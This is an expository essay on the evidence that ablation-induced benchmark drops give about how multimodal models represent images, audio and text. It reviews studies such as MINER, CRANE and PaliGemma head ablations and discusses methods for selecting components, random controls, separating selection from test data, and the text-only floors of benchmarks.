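# Benchmark drops after ablation as evidence about how multimodal models represent vision, audio and text

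## What a benchmark drop is asked to prove

A multimodal model is a neural network that accepts more than one kind of input, or modality, such as text along with images, video or audio. Chat assistants that describe photographs or transcribe recordings use these models. Researchers often study them through ablation, in which they disable part of a trained model and compare its score on a standard test with the intact model's score. If the score on a test about images falls, a researcher may conclude that the disabled part is important for images, that it processes them, or that it shows how the model represents them.

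Those conclusions differ greatly in strength, yet researchers often base all of them on the same drop in score. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the parts are and what the experiment measures.

### Inside a multimodal model

Most multimodal models join three parts. An encoder, trained in advance on images or sound, turns the raw input into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). An adapter, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the language model's input format. The language model, or decoder, then processes them in one sequence with the text. Each item in the sequence is a token, which is a word or word fragment for text and a small patch for an image. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) examines PaliGemma, a vision-language model that turns a 448-by-448-pixel picture into 1,024 tokens and passes them, ahead of the text, through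 18 decoder layers. Models that take video with sound have two encoders side by side. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) describes models in which the video and audio tokens alternate in short time windows, so that a sound sits near the frames it accompanied, and the question comes last.

Some recent models have no separate encoder. Google's Gemma-4 12B cuts an image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels and a recording into windows of 40 milliseconds, and a single linear projection feeds each piece into the decoder. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) found that the early decoder layers do the encoding instead. Up to about layer 12 of 48, the model's internal states for a recording hardly changed when the researchers swapped the text or picture that came with it. A unit in layer 5 of Gemma-4 12B may therefore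 do work that PaliGemma does in its encoder, and a finding about "vision heads" in one design may not apply to the other.

The decoder is a transformer, and its layers contain two kinds of unit that researchers commonly ablate. Both add their output to a running vector at each position in the sequence, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

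$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream before the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step. The attention term is a sum over attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position a head computes a query, compares it with a key from every position it can draw on, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and adds a correspondingly weighted mix of content from those positions. This is how information from an image patch can reach the words of a question.

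The MLP term comes from a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Its hidden units are the MLP neurons. In the formulation that *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses, the block's output is

$$y = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the block's input and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Neuron $i$ compares $x$ with its own key pattern $k_i$ and adds its value vector $v_i$ in proportion to its activation. Since heads and neurons all contribute by addition, a researcher can take out one contribution and let the rest of the computation run on.

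### Ablation and the benchmark drop

An ablation leaves a model's weights unchanged but replaces a component's output during a run so that it no longer carries its normal information. A component is any part that a researcher can disable separately, such as an attention head, a neuron, a layer, or a direction in the space of activations. The replacement can be zeros, an average, or the component's output on another input, and the choice affects the result.

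A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. For a set of components $S$ and a benchmark $B$, the benchmark drop is

$$D(S,B) = \mathrm{score}(\text{intact model}, B) - \mathrm{score}(\text{model with } S \text{ ablated}, B)$$

in percentage points. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions about pictures. The intact model answers 300 correctly (75%), and with twenty heads ablated it answers 252 correctly (63%). The drop is 12 points. Some authors divide by the intact score instead: the necessity score of Barez and colleagues would be 1 − 63/75 = 0.16, meaning that the model lost 16% of its performance. Either number is a net figure. The ablated model might have lost 60 questions that it used to get right and gained 12 that it used to get wrong, which gives the same 12 points as a clean loss of 48.

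Benchmark drops are rarely that clear in practice. Shanbhag and colleagues ranked PaliGemma's attention heads by how much they attend to image tokens, ablated the highest-ranked ones, and used a second model to judge the resulting captions and answers to questions about images.

| Heads ablated | Captions judged accurate | Drop | Answers judged accurate | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | – | 68% | – |
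| 5 | 81% | 2 | 72% | −4 |
| 10 | 78% | 5 | 72% | −4 |
| 20 | 66% | 17 | 68% | 0 |

The heads were labeled "vision heads" before anyone ablated them. Removing twenty of them lowered the captioning score by 17 points but did not lower the question answering score, although both tasks include an image. The paper treats these results as causal evidence that removing such heads degrades the model's outputs. The results support that claim for captioning, but whether "vision heads" is an accurate name is a separate question.

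### Four claims of rising strength

Take the invented team again, with its twenty heads and its 12-point drop on an image benchmark. It could write any of these sentences in its abstract:

1. These heads matter for this benchmark.
2. These heads matter more for images than for text or audio.
3. These heads process images.
4. These heads show how the model represents images.

Sentence 1 is a claim that the component is necessary, in the sense that the model performs worse on a task when a stated intervention removes it. The claim holds for one model, one benchmark and one kind of ablation. A drop alone is not quite enough to support it, because removing any twenty heads might lower the score. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the drop with the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen components.

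To show selectivity, meaning that the heads matter more for images than for other modalities, the team needs at least one benchmark in another modality and some allowance for damage that would hurt the model at everything. Barez and colleagues offer a ratio for this, the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on the target and all the controls. If ablating the twenty heads lowers scores by 12 points on images, 3 on audio and 1 on text, the ratio is 12/16, or 0.75. Heads can be necessary for a behaviour and still have a low ratio. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with two largely separate sets of heads, one critical for naming objects and the other for locating them. Ablating the naming heads still badly damaged the model's ability to locate objects.

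A claim that a component processes visual information goes beyond any pattern of scores. It means that information from the image enters the component, which moves or transforms it on the way to the answer. A selective drop is consistent with this claim, but also with other explanations. For instance, captions tend to be longer than answers to short questions. Ablating a head that helps keep long descriptions coherent would therefore cause a large drop in captioning and none in question answering, much as in the PaliGemma table, even if the head handled nothing visual.

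The last sentence adds the most. A representation, in the sense used here, is the information that a model's internal states carry about an input, the form that information takes, and the way later computation uses it. A head can process images in a perfectly good sense, say by fetching what an image token contains, while the representation itself took shape elsewhere. PaliGemma may be a case of this. Shanbhag and colleagues copied the states of image tokens from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17, overwriting what was there, and the model's output barely moved: the average divergence between the output distributions was 0.20, against 34.23 for the same operation on text tokens. They infer that the encoder delivers the image nearly finished and that the decoder mostly retrieves from it. (The small number has another possible reading, that the late layers make little use of those states at all.)

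The four claims do not form a strict chain of implication. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sets out a similar scale with six levels, starting from the claim that a feature is statistically encoded in a model's activations. It describes the levels as commitments to evidence, without claiming that each one entails the next. Here, too, a claim higher on the scale can be true when a lower one is false. Ablating a component that processes images may cause no drop if later components make up for its absence.

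A published paper can move from the weaker claims on this scale to the stronger ones within a few pages. In *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) sorted reasoning steps into eight functions, such as "low-level visual reception" (colour, shape, position), and trained a simple classifier on each head's activity to find the heads that best predicted each function. When they suppressed the top 10% of heads for low-level visual reception, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 12.9% of low-level visual questions correctly, compared with 70.97% when they suppressed as many random heads. This is strong evidence that the model needs those heads for such questions. Masking the heads for a different function did less harm, which supports selectivity between functions. The paper then makes claims about "functional specialization" and the "cognitive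 organization" of these models. But a head that only detects the type of question could also predict the function and lower accuracy when suppressed. Jiang and colleagues checked that phrasing and length overlapped across the eight functions, which rules out the simplest form of this explanation, though the heads could still be responding to what the question is about.

### The case for ablation

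Despite these limits, defenders of ablation have a good argument. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) contrasts ablation with the earlier practice of mapping where a head's attention falls and treating the map as an explanation. Research from 2019 undermined that practice by showing that very different attention patterns could yield the same predictions. An attention map, or a record of which neurons are active when a picture is present, shows only a correlation. The activity might cause the answer, or something earlier in the network might cause both the activity and the answer.

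Ablation directly tests whether a component affects a model's answer. The researcher sets the component's output and lets the rest of the network compute from it as usual, so any change in the answer must come through that component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) note the parallel with lesion methods in neuroscience and cite an earlier proposal to treat ablation as the gold standard of evidence in interpretability. A network is in some ways much better suited to this method than a brain, because its computation graph is its causal graph and is fully known, and the researcher can run the same input with and without the intervention as often as needed.

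Suharitdamrong and colleagues blocked attention in a multimodal model and found that strong late-layer attention to video can have no measurable effect on accuracy. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which takes video with sound, the final token's attention to video jumps at layer 31 and stays high to the end. The attention map alone would suggest that the model uses the video just before it answers. The researchers blocked that attention from layer 31 onwards, a relative of ablation that cuts connections but leaves components in place. Accuracy on a benchmark of questions about speakers in videos was 42.24% both before and after. It was 42.52% when they stopped all text tokens from attending to either video or audio in those layers. The attention had gone to a few "sink" tokens, which draw large weights because of their extreme activations and which contributed nothing measurable to the answer.

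Interventions can also be used to control a model's output. Kadem and Zheng point to work by Basile and colleagues, who reversed the sign of the outputs of colour-associated heads in a vision-language model and got descriptions without colour words. Amplifying the same heads filled the descriptions with colour words.

Ablation does provide causal evidence, but what that evidence shows is disputed. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use Judea Pearl's ladder, which separates claims about association, claims about intervention, and counterfactual claims about a single case. An ablation result supports a claim about intervention, namely that this edit changes this metric on these prompts. Concluding that the component is *the* mechanism takes further assumptions that the experiment does not test. Kadem and Zheng also concede that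 ablation mostly tests whether a component is required for a behaviour, and leaves open whether the component is enough to explain it.

### From necessity to representation

If a slide show has a recorded soundtrack, removing the projector's bulb makes the pictures disappear while the sound keeps playing. The bulb is necessary for showing the pictures, and removing it affects only them, but it doesn't contain any of the pictures.

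*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review spanning philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, separates four things people may mean when they call an internal state a representation: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, later stages can use its format, and those stages do use it. Ablation provides evidence about the last of these, but that evidence is incomplete. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that Harding proposed in 2023, among them that a pattern of activity must bear information about the thing represented and that the system must use *that information* for its task. A benchmark drop shows that the model uses the component's output, but the output may contain much besides information about the image, and the drop does not show which part the model needed.

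The same gap has existed in biology for decades. Researchers have long known that the optic tectum, a region of the frog's brain, responds to small dark moving spots and mediates the frog's strike at prey. But as Baker and colleagues point out, researchers still disagree about the format and content of the tectum's representation.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows how much evidence can accumulate without establishing what a component represents. Its experiments used text-only models, a simpler setting. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating five heads cut the log-probability of correct answers about clock-time arithmetic by 1.875 nats (natural-log units), and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. A simple classifier could identify the type of task from the heads' activity. Restoring the leading head's normal output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.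 By the usual standards, this head appears to carry the requested operation.

Quirke then moved the head's activity from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. If the head represented addition, the model should have shifted towards the sum. The log-probability of the sum rose by 1.209, but a control transplant from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The head had carried over the general context of the prompt, and nothing specific to addition.

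## Selecting the components to test, with a published example

LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that answers questions about images, has about 455,000 neurons, according to *MMNeuron* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2024). Ablating each one alone and rerunning a 400-question benchmark would take about 182 million runs of the model, and most of the resulting drops would be too small to tell from noise. Researchers therefore rank the components first, using a score that takes less computation, and ablate the top-ranked ones as a group. The drop they publish measures the effect of ablating the whole group, so its meaning depends on what the score measured.

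### Ranking neurons by activity

The score that takes the least compute is how often a neuron is active. Researchers run the model on the inputs they care about, such as images, and compute the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero. Others use the neuron's average or maximum activation.

All of these scores ignore how active a neuron is on other types of input. A neuron active on 90% of image tokens will rank above one active on 60%, even if the first is also active on 90% of text and audio tokens and the second on only 5%, which makes the second more specific to images. The model may also need constantly active neurons for every type of input. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in text models, disabling the neurons with the highest activation lowers accuracy by at least 20%, while disabling random neurons lowers it by less than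 1%. One would therefore expect a ranking by activation size to produce a large drop and a flat random control, whatever inputs the researchers used to make it.

Comparing a neuron's activity across kinds of input helps a good deal. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, searched three speech models for neurons tied to single emotions. They ranked the neurons by several rules, zeroed the top 0.5%, and measured accuracy on recordings that they had kept out of the ranking. If the neurons really belong to anger, zeroing them should hurt the recognition of anger and spare the other emotions. These are the changes in accuracy for one of the models, Audio Flamingo 3, in percentage points:

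| Ranking rule | Neurons' own emotion | Other emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Activation frequency | −34.62 | −35.30 |
| Entropy of frequencies across emotions | −6.49 | −1.88 |
| Deviation from the neuron's average frequency | −15.17 | −1.96 |
| Margin over the runner-up emotion | −14.63 | +0.70 |

Ablating random neurons changed accuracy by −0.13 points. Selecting neurons by frequency gave by far the largest drop, but also the least specific one. A team that tested its "anger neurons" only on angry recordings would have reported a drop of about 35 points and missed that accuracy fell as much for every other emotion. In another model, Kimi-Audio, ablating the neurons selected by frequency barely changed accuracy (+0.27 and −0.55), so this method can select neurons that affect every emotion or neurons that have little effect on any.

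The entropy rule has a different flaw. Researchers first rescale a neuron's activation frequencies so that they add up to one across categories, then compute

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

and keep the neurons with the lowest values, whose activity is concentrated in one or two categories. But the rescaling discards how often the neuron is active in total. A neuron that fires on 0.4% of angry tokens and on nothing else gets an entropy of zero, the best possible score, though it is silent almost all the time.

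Huo and colleagues used this rule to find neurons for five kinds of image, including medical pictures, scanned documents and satellite photographs. Silencing these neurons had little effect on scores. The largest fall in LLaVA-NeXT was on satellite images, from 42.5% to 38.5%, and its score on driving scenes rose from 20.6% to 24.2%. They conclude that these models fail to make full use of domain-specific information. The results fit another explanation just as well, that the rule found neurons which respond to a domain but contribute little to the answers.

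### Ranking heads by attention to the image

For attention heads, the usual score is the share of attention that goes to image tokens. This share is high by default. In the prompts that *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) analyzes, about 576 of 650 tokens come from the image. A head that spread its attention evenly over the prompt, regardless of content, would give 89% of it to the image and look like a visual head.

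*Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) adds a second measure, the entropy of a head's attention within the image, to find heads with both a high share and low entropy. This excludes the head with evenly spread attention, but not a head whose attention is fixed on one of the "sink" tokens that Suharitdamrong and colleagues found to contribute nothing measurable, since that head also meets both criteria.

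Attention-based rankings still identify important heads better than chance. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* found that accuracy on three benchmarks fell faster when its top-ranked heads were masked than when random heads were, though late-layer heads had little effect. *SparseMM* (2025), which scores heads by their response to visual concepts, also found that masking its top-scoring heads hurt performance much more than masking the same share of random heads. These rankings therefore include many heads that affect accuracy, along with some that attend to the image but have little effect on it.

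### Attribution and measured effects

Attribution methods estimate how much each component contributed to the output. *Attribution patching* does this for all components at once, using the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes:

$$\hat{\Delta}_i = (a_i' - a_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the component's activation, $a_i'$ is the value that would replace it, and $m$ is a measure of performance such as the log-probability of the correct answer. This brings the ranking closer to the model's behaviour than any count of activity does, but it extends a straight line from a single point. Suppose that $m$ stays flat while a neuron's activation rises from 0 to 7, and then climbs by one unit for each further unit of activation. At an activation of 8 the gradient is 1, so the formula predicts that zeroing the neuron will cost 8 units.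 The true cost is 1. Because the estimate is proportional to the change in activation, a very active neuron can reach the top of the ranking this way with little real influence. (Attribution methods also disagree with one another, a problem for the later discussion of general damage.)

The most direct way to select components is to ablate candidates one at a time and measure the effect. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) does this in a text model for single dimensions of attention head outputs. Each dimension's score is the average fall in the log-probability of the correct answer when that dimension is set to zero. The paper compares this with a correlational score, which measures how well the dimension's activity level predicts whether a text is about computer networks or something ordinary. The two rankings can disagree because the correlational score doesn't use the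 model's output, so a dimension can predict the topic very well even if nothing later in the network depends on it.

Measuring the effect of ablating a component shows whether it matters on the inputs tested. To show that the component is selective for one kind of input, the researcher also has to measure the effect on other kinds.

### Activity against relevance: CRANE

Le and Li (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *CRANE*. They looked for neurons specific to English, Chinese or Vietnamese in LLaMA2-7B, a text-only model, but the same logic applies to modalities. They ranked neurons by activity using LAPE, the entropy rule applied to languages.

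CRANE's own ranking starts from relevance propagation, an attribution method that divides the model's output score backwards among the neurons, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. Le and Li computed each neuron's relevance on many texts in each language. They then selected neurons whose relevance was concentrated in occasional large values for one language but not the others. They measured this with kurtosis, which is high when most values lie near the average and a few lie far from it. Finally, they zeroed equal numbers of neurons from each ranking and from a random selection. The method selects neurons by attribution and uses ablation afterwards as a check, although the paper describes it as causal analysis.

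The table gives accuracy, in percent, on a benchmark in the language that each set of neurons was supposed to serve:

| Target language | Intact | LAPE neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | CRANE neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.79 | 45.76 | 42.49 | 34.83 |
| Vietnamese | 37.22 | 38.33 | 36.00 | 22.33 |
| Chinese | 34.70 | 34.10 | 31.65 | 33.14 |

In all three languages, ablating the neurons that LAPE selected did less damage than ablating random ones. That makes sense if LAPE favours rarely active neurons, since a random draw will include some of the frequently active neurons that the model relies on. Ablating CRANE's English and Vietnamese sets did far more damage than ablating random sets, but ablating its Chinese set did less.

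Even where CRANE worked, it was better at finding important neurons than at finding neurons specific to one language. Zeroing the Vietnamese set lowered the English score to 35.17%, almost as low as zeroing the English set did. Le and Li call the specialization selective but "non-exclusive", which is a fair description of the Vietnamese set, since zeroing it lowered the Vietnamese score by 14.9 points and the English score by 10.6.

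### Why selection and testing need separate data

Suppose a team ablates 1,000 heads one by one and scores each ablated model on the same 400 questions. Suppose also that none of the heads matters, but each ablation changes 36 answers by chance, with each change equally likely to be from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The net change then has a standard deviation of 6 questions, or 1.5 percentage points, and the largest drop among the 1,000 heads will average about 4.9 points. If the team reports that drop, it is reporting a chance result, and the same head's expected drop on 400 fresh questions is zero.

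Ranking neurons by activity is less prone to this error because it does not use the answers. It can still select neurons that respond to particular words or pictures in the selection items, and those neurons may not matter on new items.

The same error occurs when researchers try many selection rules and report the one with the largest drop. With the same noise, and forty rules that all select harmless groups, the largest drop would exceed the average by about 3.2 points. The problem is harder to see when the rules really differ, because the largest drop may be real but still be poor evidence of what the method usually finds. A team can avoid this by choosing the rule on one set of questions and reporting its result on another. Otherwise, it can publish the results for every rule it tried and give the random control as many attempts as the method had.

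Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, selected heads using training questions and tested them on separate ones. They looked for heads that help Mistral-7B, a text model, produce country names, and ranked them by how well the directions for country words could reconstruct each head's output. As a control, they drew ten random sets that excluded the selected heads but had the same number of heads per layer. Reversing the output of eight selected heads noticeably lowered scores on questions with a country as the answer, while scores on the remaining questions declined more gradually. They also tried a simpler ranking, by how strongly each head's output favoured country words in the vocabulary. Reversing the heads it selected hurt both groups of questions equally, because the model needs those heads for answering questions in general.

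Researchers can easily tune the number of neurons they ablate to get a good result. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how to handle this choice in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*. They selected neurons on a fifth of the data and subtracted each neuron's average activity on other labels, so that constantly active neurons would not rank highest. They then zeroed groups of 14 different sizes and reported the results for every size. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy on recognizing emotions began a lasting decline once they had silenced 1,618 emotion neurons, whereas accuracy on unrelated audio tasks held until 71,812. They did not keep selection and test data fully separate, because they took the group sizes for a later steering experiment from the test data, as they acknowledge.

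*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further. It selects the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and reports only their effect on other tasks, on the grounds that a drop on the selection task would be trivial.

Repeating a study on new data is another check. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined neurons that an earlier report had linked to false statements by language models, and found smaller effects. The paper attributes the difference to stricter labels and smaller sets of neurons. If the original estimates were inflated, a repetition would also find smaller effects, and one repetition on two closely related models cannot separate these causes.

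### MINER's four stages

In *MINER*, Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024) used neuron selection to search for "modality-specific neurons" in Qwen2-VL, which takes text, images and video, and in Qwen2-Audio, which takes text and sound. Newer models have long since replaced both, but the study is still a useful example because it reports results for many selections, not only the best one. The method has four stages.

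1. *Separate the modalities.* The researchers sort the input tokens into text, image, video, audio and "special" tokens, the separators and placeholders that the model's input format adds. Attention mixes information between these groups, so they have to assume that most of it stays where it started. In support, they report much more attention within groups than between them.
2. *Score each neuron for each group.* They use five measures: the share of tokens with positive activation, the mean activation, the maximum, and two averages weighted by attention. A weighted sum combines them.
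3. *Add up the scores* over many samples and datasets, which gives every neuron one number per modality.
4. *Select about 2% of the neurons*, the highest-scoring ones. Four strategies differ in whether each layer, each modality, both or neither must get an equal quota.

The researchers then set the selected neurons' outputs to zero and rerun the benchmarks.

None of the four stages compares a neuron's score for one modality with its score for another. A neuron that is very active on image tokens gets onto the image list even if it is just as active on text. Huang and colleagues mention that the lists can overlap, so the final number of neurons may fall short of the target. Some overlap would be expected if the model's most active neurons are highly active across modalities. The selection therefore gives no support for calling the neurons "specific", and that evidence would have to come from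 the ablations.

### What MINER's tables show

According to the abstract, silencing 2% of neurons cut the average score from 0.56 to 0.24 in Qwen2-VL and from 0.69 to 0.31 in Qwen2-Audio. The random controls indicate that the method finds neurons these models need. In ten comparisons, masking the same number of random neurons left the score at 0.89 or 0.90, compared with 0.90 for the intact Qwen2-VL on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in pictures. Setting random neurons to slightly negative values also did no harm.

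The main experiments can't show whether the neurons are specific to a modality, because Huang and colleagues silenced the neurons for all modalities together. The scores therefore don't separate the effect of the image neurons from that of the audio neurons. In one smaller experiment they silenced the groups separately, and performance fell further with each group they added. But they ran it only on image captions, so it could not show whether silencing image neurons leaves performance on text intact.

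Each mask (the set of neurons to silence) comes from one dataset or several combined. For Qwen2-Audio, the datasets were MMLU, a text-only exam with four options per question; LibriSpeech, which tests speech transcription; and VocalSound, in which the model sorts coughs, laughs and similar sounds into six classes.

| Mask selected on | MMLU | LibriSpeech | VocalSound | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
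| No mask | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| MMLU | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| LibriSpeech | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| VocalSound | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

(The MMLU row is identified by elimination: three datasets allow seven combinations, the table has seven masked rows, and the other six are accounted for.)

Scores fell most on MMLU, an exam with no audio. Every mask, including those selected only on recordings, lowered its score to 0.00 or 0.01. Guessing among four options would give about 0.25, so a model that had only lost its knowledge should have stayed near that level. A score of zero suggests that the model stopped giving answers the scoring could recognize. The model could still write, since it transcribed speech at 0.81 or better under most masks. Perhaps the masks removed something needed to process long exam prompts or reply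 with a letter. Either way, a fall to zero on MMLU adds 0.40 to the sum used to calculate the average, even though this drop is unrelated to hearing.

The MMLU mask also hurt speech recognition more than the LibriSpeech mask did, lowering the score from 0.94 to 0.53 rather than 0.85. If the selection captured modalities, the LibriSpeech mask should have done more damage. The MMLU mask may have hurt transcription because a transcript is text and the model needs its text machinery to write one. But in that case, a drop on an audio benchmark no longer indicates that the mask removed audio neurons.

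Qwen2-VL shows a milder version of the same pattern. The mask behind the headline result came from combining MMLU, a text-only exam, with MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short videos. Under this mask, MMLU fell from 0.69 to 0.41 and MSVD-QA from 0.51 to 0.31, a loss of about 40% each. TextVQA fell from 0.90 to 0.40. The damage was heavy on all three benchmarks, with no sign that text was spared.

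### How much depended on the choice of mask

Both headline averages are the lowest that Huang and colleagues obtained, out of 15 masks for Qwen2-VL and 7 for Qwen2-Audio. The median mask lowered Qwen2-VL's average by 0.15, to 0.41, compared with a headline drop of 0.32. For Qwen2-Audio, the median mask lowered the average by 0.30, to 0.39, compared with a headline drop of 0.38. The search over datasets roughly doubled the apparent effect for Qwen2-VL and increased it modestly for Qwen2-Audio.

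The paper treats a larger drop as a sign of a better mask, and says that adding datasets can improve the quality of the neurons. By that standard, its own broadest selections did poorly. The mask drawn from all four Qwen2-VL datasets left the average at 0.46. The researchers also used the size of the drop to choose what share of neurons to silence. Silencing 1% had little effect and 5% nearly destroyed performance, so they settled on 2%.

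Another table crosses ten ways of weighting the activity measures with the four selection strategies. Of these 40 recipes, 36 left the score above 0.80, and the median was between 0.85 and 0.86, only four or five points below the random control. One recipe, which weighted mean and maximum activation equally and set no quotas for layers or modalities, lowered the score to 0.17. Adding any kind of quota to that recipe brought the score back to between 0.81 and 0.83. Without quotas, the mean alone gave 0.89 and the maximum alone gave 0.85.

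Noise in the benchmark could not produce a fall from 0.90 to 0.17. More likely, that one recipe happened to include a few neurons that the model needs to run properly, and neighbouring recipes did not include them. If so, the result is evidence about those few neurons. A researcher could find them by restoring the silenced neurons in batches until the score recovered, but Huang and colleagues do not report such a test.

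They also do not describe using separate items to select neurons and to score the ablated model. Any overlap probably inflated the drops less than the choice among masks did, because the ranking uses activations and not answers.

### Later tests of the approach

Zhao and colleagues cite MINER among the sources for their workflow, in which they record activations, select neurons and silence them. They did not rerun MINER's masks, but one of its five measures is activation frequency, which did so much indiscriminate damage in Audio Flamingo 3. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a later model from the same family as the two in MINER, silencing neurons selected by frequency lowered accuracy by 7.62 points on their own emotion and 7.33 on the others. Huang and colleagues had already found frequency to be the weakest of MINER's measures. The rules that worked for Zhao and colleagues all compare a neuron's activity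 across categories, which none of MINER's five measures does.

MINER's datasets also differ in ways other than modality. An algebra question and a recording of a cough differ in content, prompt and kind of answer, and a neuron might respond to any of these. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) reduces the problem by prompting for the same piece of knowledge through text alone, through an image, and through both, then ranking neurons by their contribution in each condition.

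A fairer test of MINER's idea would need few new tools. A team could rank neurons by their image score minus their text score on half of the data, silence only the image set, and run both TextVQA and MMLU on the other half. If TextVQA scores fell and MMLU scores held steady, that would be initial evidence for calling them image neurons.

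## Choosing benchmarks that depend on the modality

Silencing a model's image neurons and rerunning TextVQA and the text-only MMLU is a fair test only if TextVQA requires the images. If the model can answer most of the questions from their wording, it could lose the ability to process images and still score almost as well. Its score could also drop sharply while that ability remains intact, because answering questions about images also requires language, general knowledge and replies in the expected format.

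### What else an image benchmark tests

The simplest check is to ask the question without the image. The intact model's score is then the text-only floor. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) ran this check on 18 vision-language benchmarks with 23,250 questions in total. Five models from different companies answered every question eight times without its image. On average, they got 66.7% right on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of college-level problems with figures.

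Video benchmarks have the same weakness. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, gave seven models the questions and answer options from three of them, with neither the video nor its subtitles. The table gives the percentage correct for the oldest and the most accurate of the seven:

| Benchmark | Random choice | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 25.0 | 47.0 | 58.2 |
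| VideoMMMU | 9.8 | 38.6 | 61.1 |
| MMVU | 19.8 | 46.6 | 63.4 |

Zhang and colleagues sorted the questions that models can answer this way into four types. In the first, the wording reveals the answer. For example, a model asked how a cookie changes after someone decorates it can pick "It becomes more colorful". The second type requires only general knowledge, such as that people descend cliffs on ropes. The third has implausible options that a model can rule out, such as someone pouring cooking oil onto the floor on purpose. In the fourth, the model guesses a likely scene, such as a cat grooming itself, and happens to be right.

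A generic answer to a short question is often right, which may explain why PaliGemma's question answering score held steady when its captions got worse. Shanbhag and colleagues found that with 50 heads ablated, the model's captions relied heavily on generic expectations about what pictures contain, and a generic caption is usually wrong about the specific picture.

The score also depends on the form of the reply. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, looked at 185 replies to audio questions where the format made scoring difficult. The benchmarks' official scorers, which match strings of text, agreed with human markers on 26.0% of them, while a language model acting as judge agreed on 97.2%. A string matcher may therefore record a large drop when an ablation only makes a model wordier. *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice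 evaluation* (2025) found that rewording the wrong options lowered accuracy more than reordering the options or rephrasing the question did. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, avoid the scoring problem by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A to D instead of having it write a reply.

Benchmark scores also depend on reasoning. When Yuan and colleagues classified the errors that Gemini 3.1 Pro made on their filtered benchmark, 22.8% were errors in visual perception, while 41.5% were errors in reasoning about what the model had perceived correctly. An ablated model may fail in different ways from an intact one, but it can still make any of these errors.

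### The margin above the floor

The part of a score that depends on the modality is the full score minus the text-only floor. This difference is the margin:

$$M(B) = \mathrm{score}(\text{intact model}, B) - \mathrm{score}(\text{intact model}, B \text{ without the image})$$

For an audio benchmark, the recording takes the place of the image. Both scores have to come from the model that the researcher plans to ablate, because floors differ greatly between models. The table shows margins on MMAU, a general audio benchmark that Foo and colleagues tested, and on a benchmark of medical recordings from *MedMosaic* (2026):

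| Benchmark | Model | With audio (%) | Without audio (%) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | Audio Flamingo 3 | 75.0 | 60.9 | 14.1 |
| MMAU | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 74.8 | 48.7 | 26.1 |
| MMAU | DeSTA-2.5 | 65.2 | 28.1 | 37.1 |
| MedMosaic | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 42.8 | 30.8 | 12.0 |
| MedMosaic | Audio Flamingo 3 | 24.1 | 21.0 | 3.1 |

Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B have nearly the same full score on MMAU, but a 20-point drop would mean different things in the two models. Qwen2.5-Omni would fall to 54.8%, still above its score without audio. Audio Flamingo 3 would fall to 55%, about six points below its score without audio. On MedMosaic, Audio Flamingo 3 gains only 3.1 points from the recordings, so an ablation there could reveal very little about how it processes audio. The MedMosaic paper calls the loss without audio "substantial" for every model it tested, but that overstates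 Audio Flamingo 3's 3.1-point loss.

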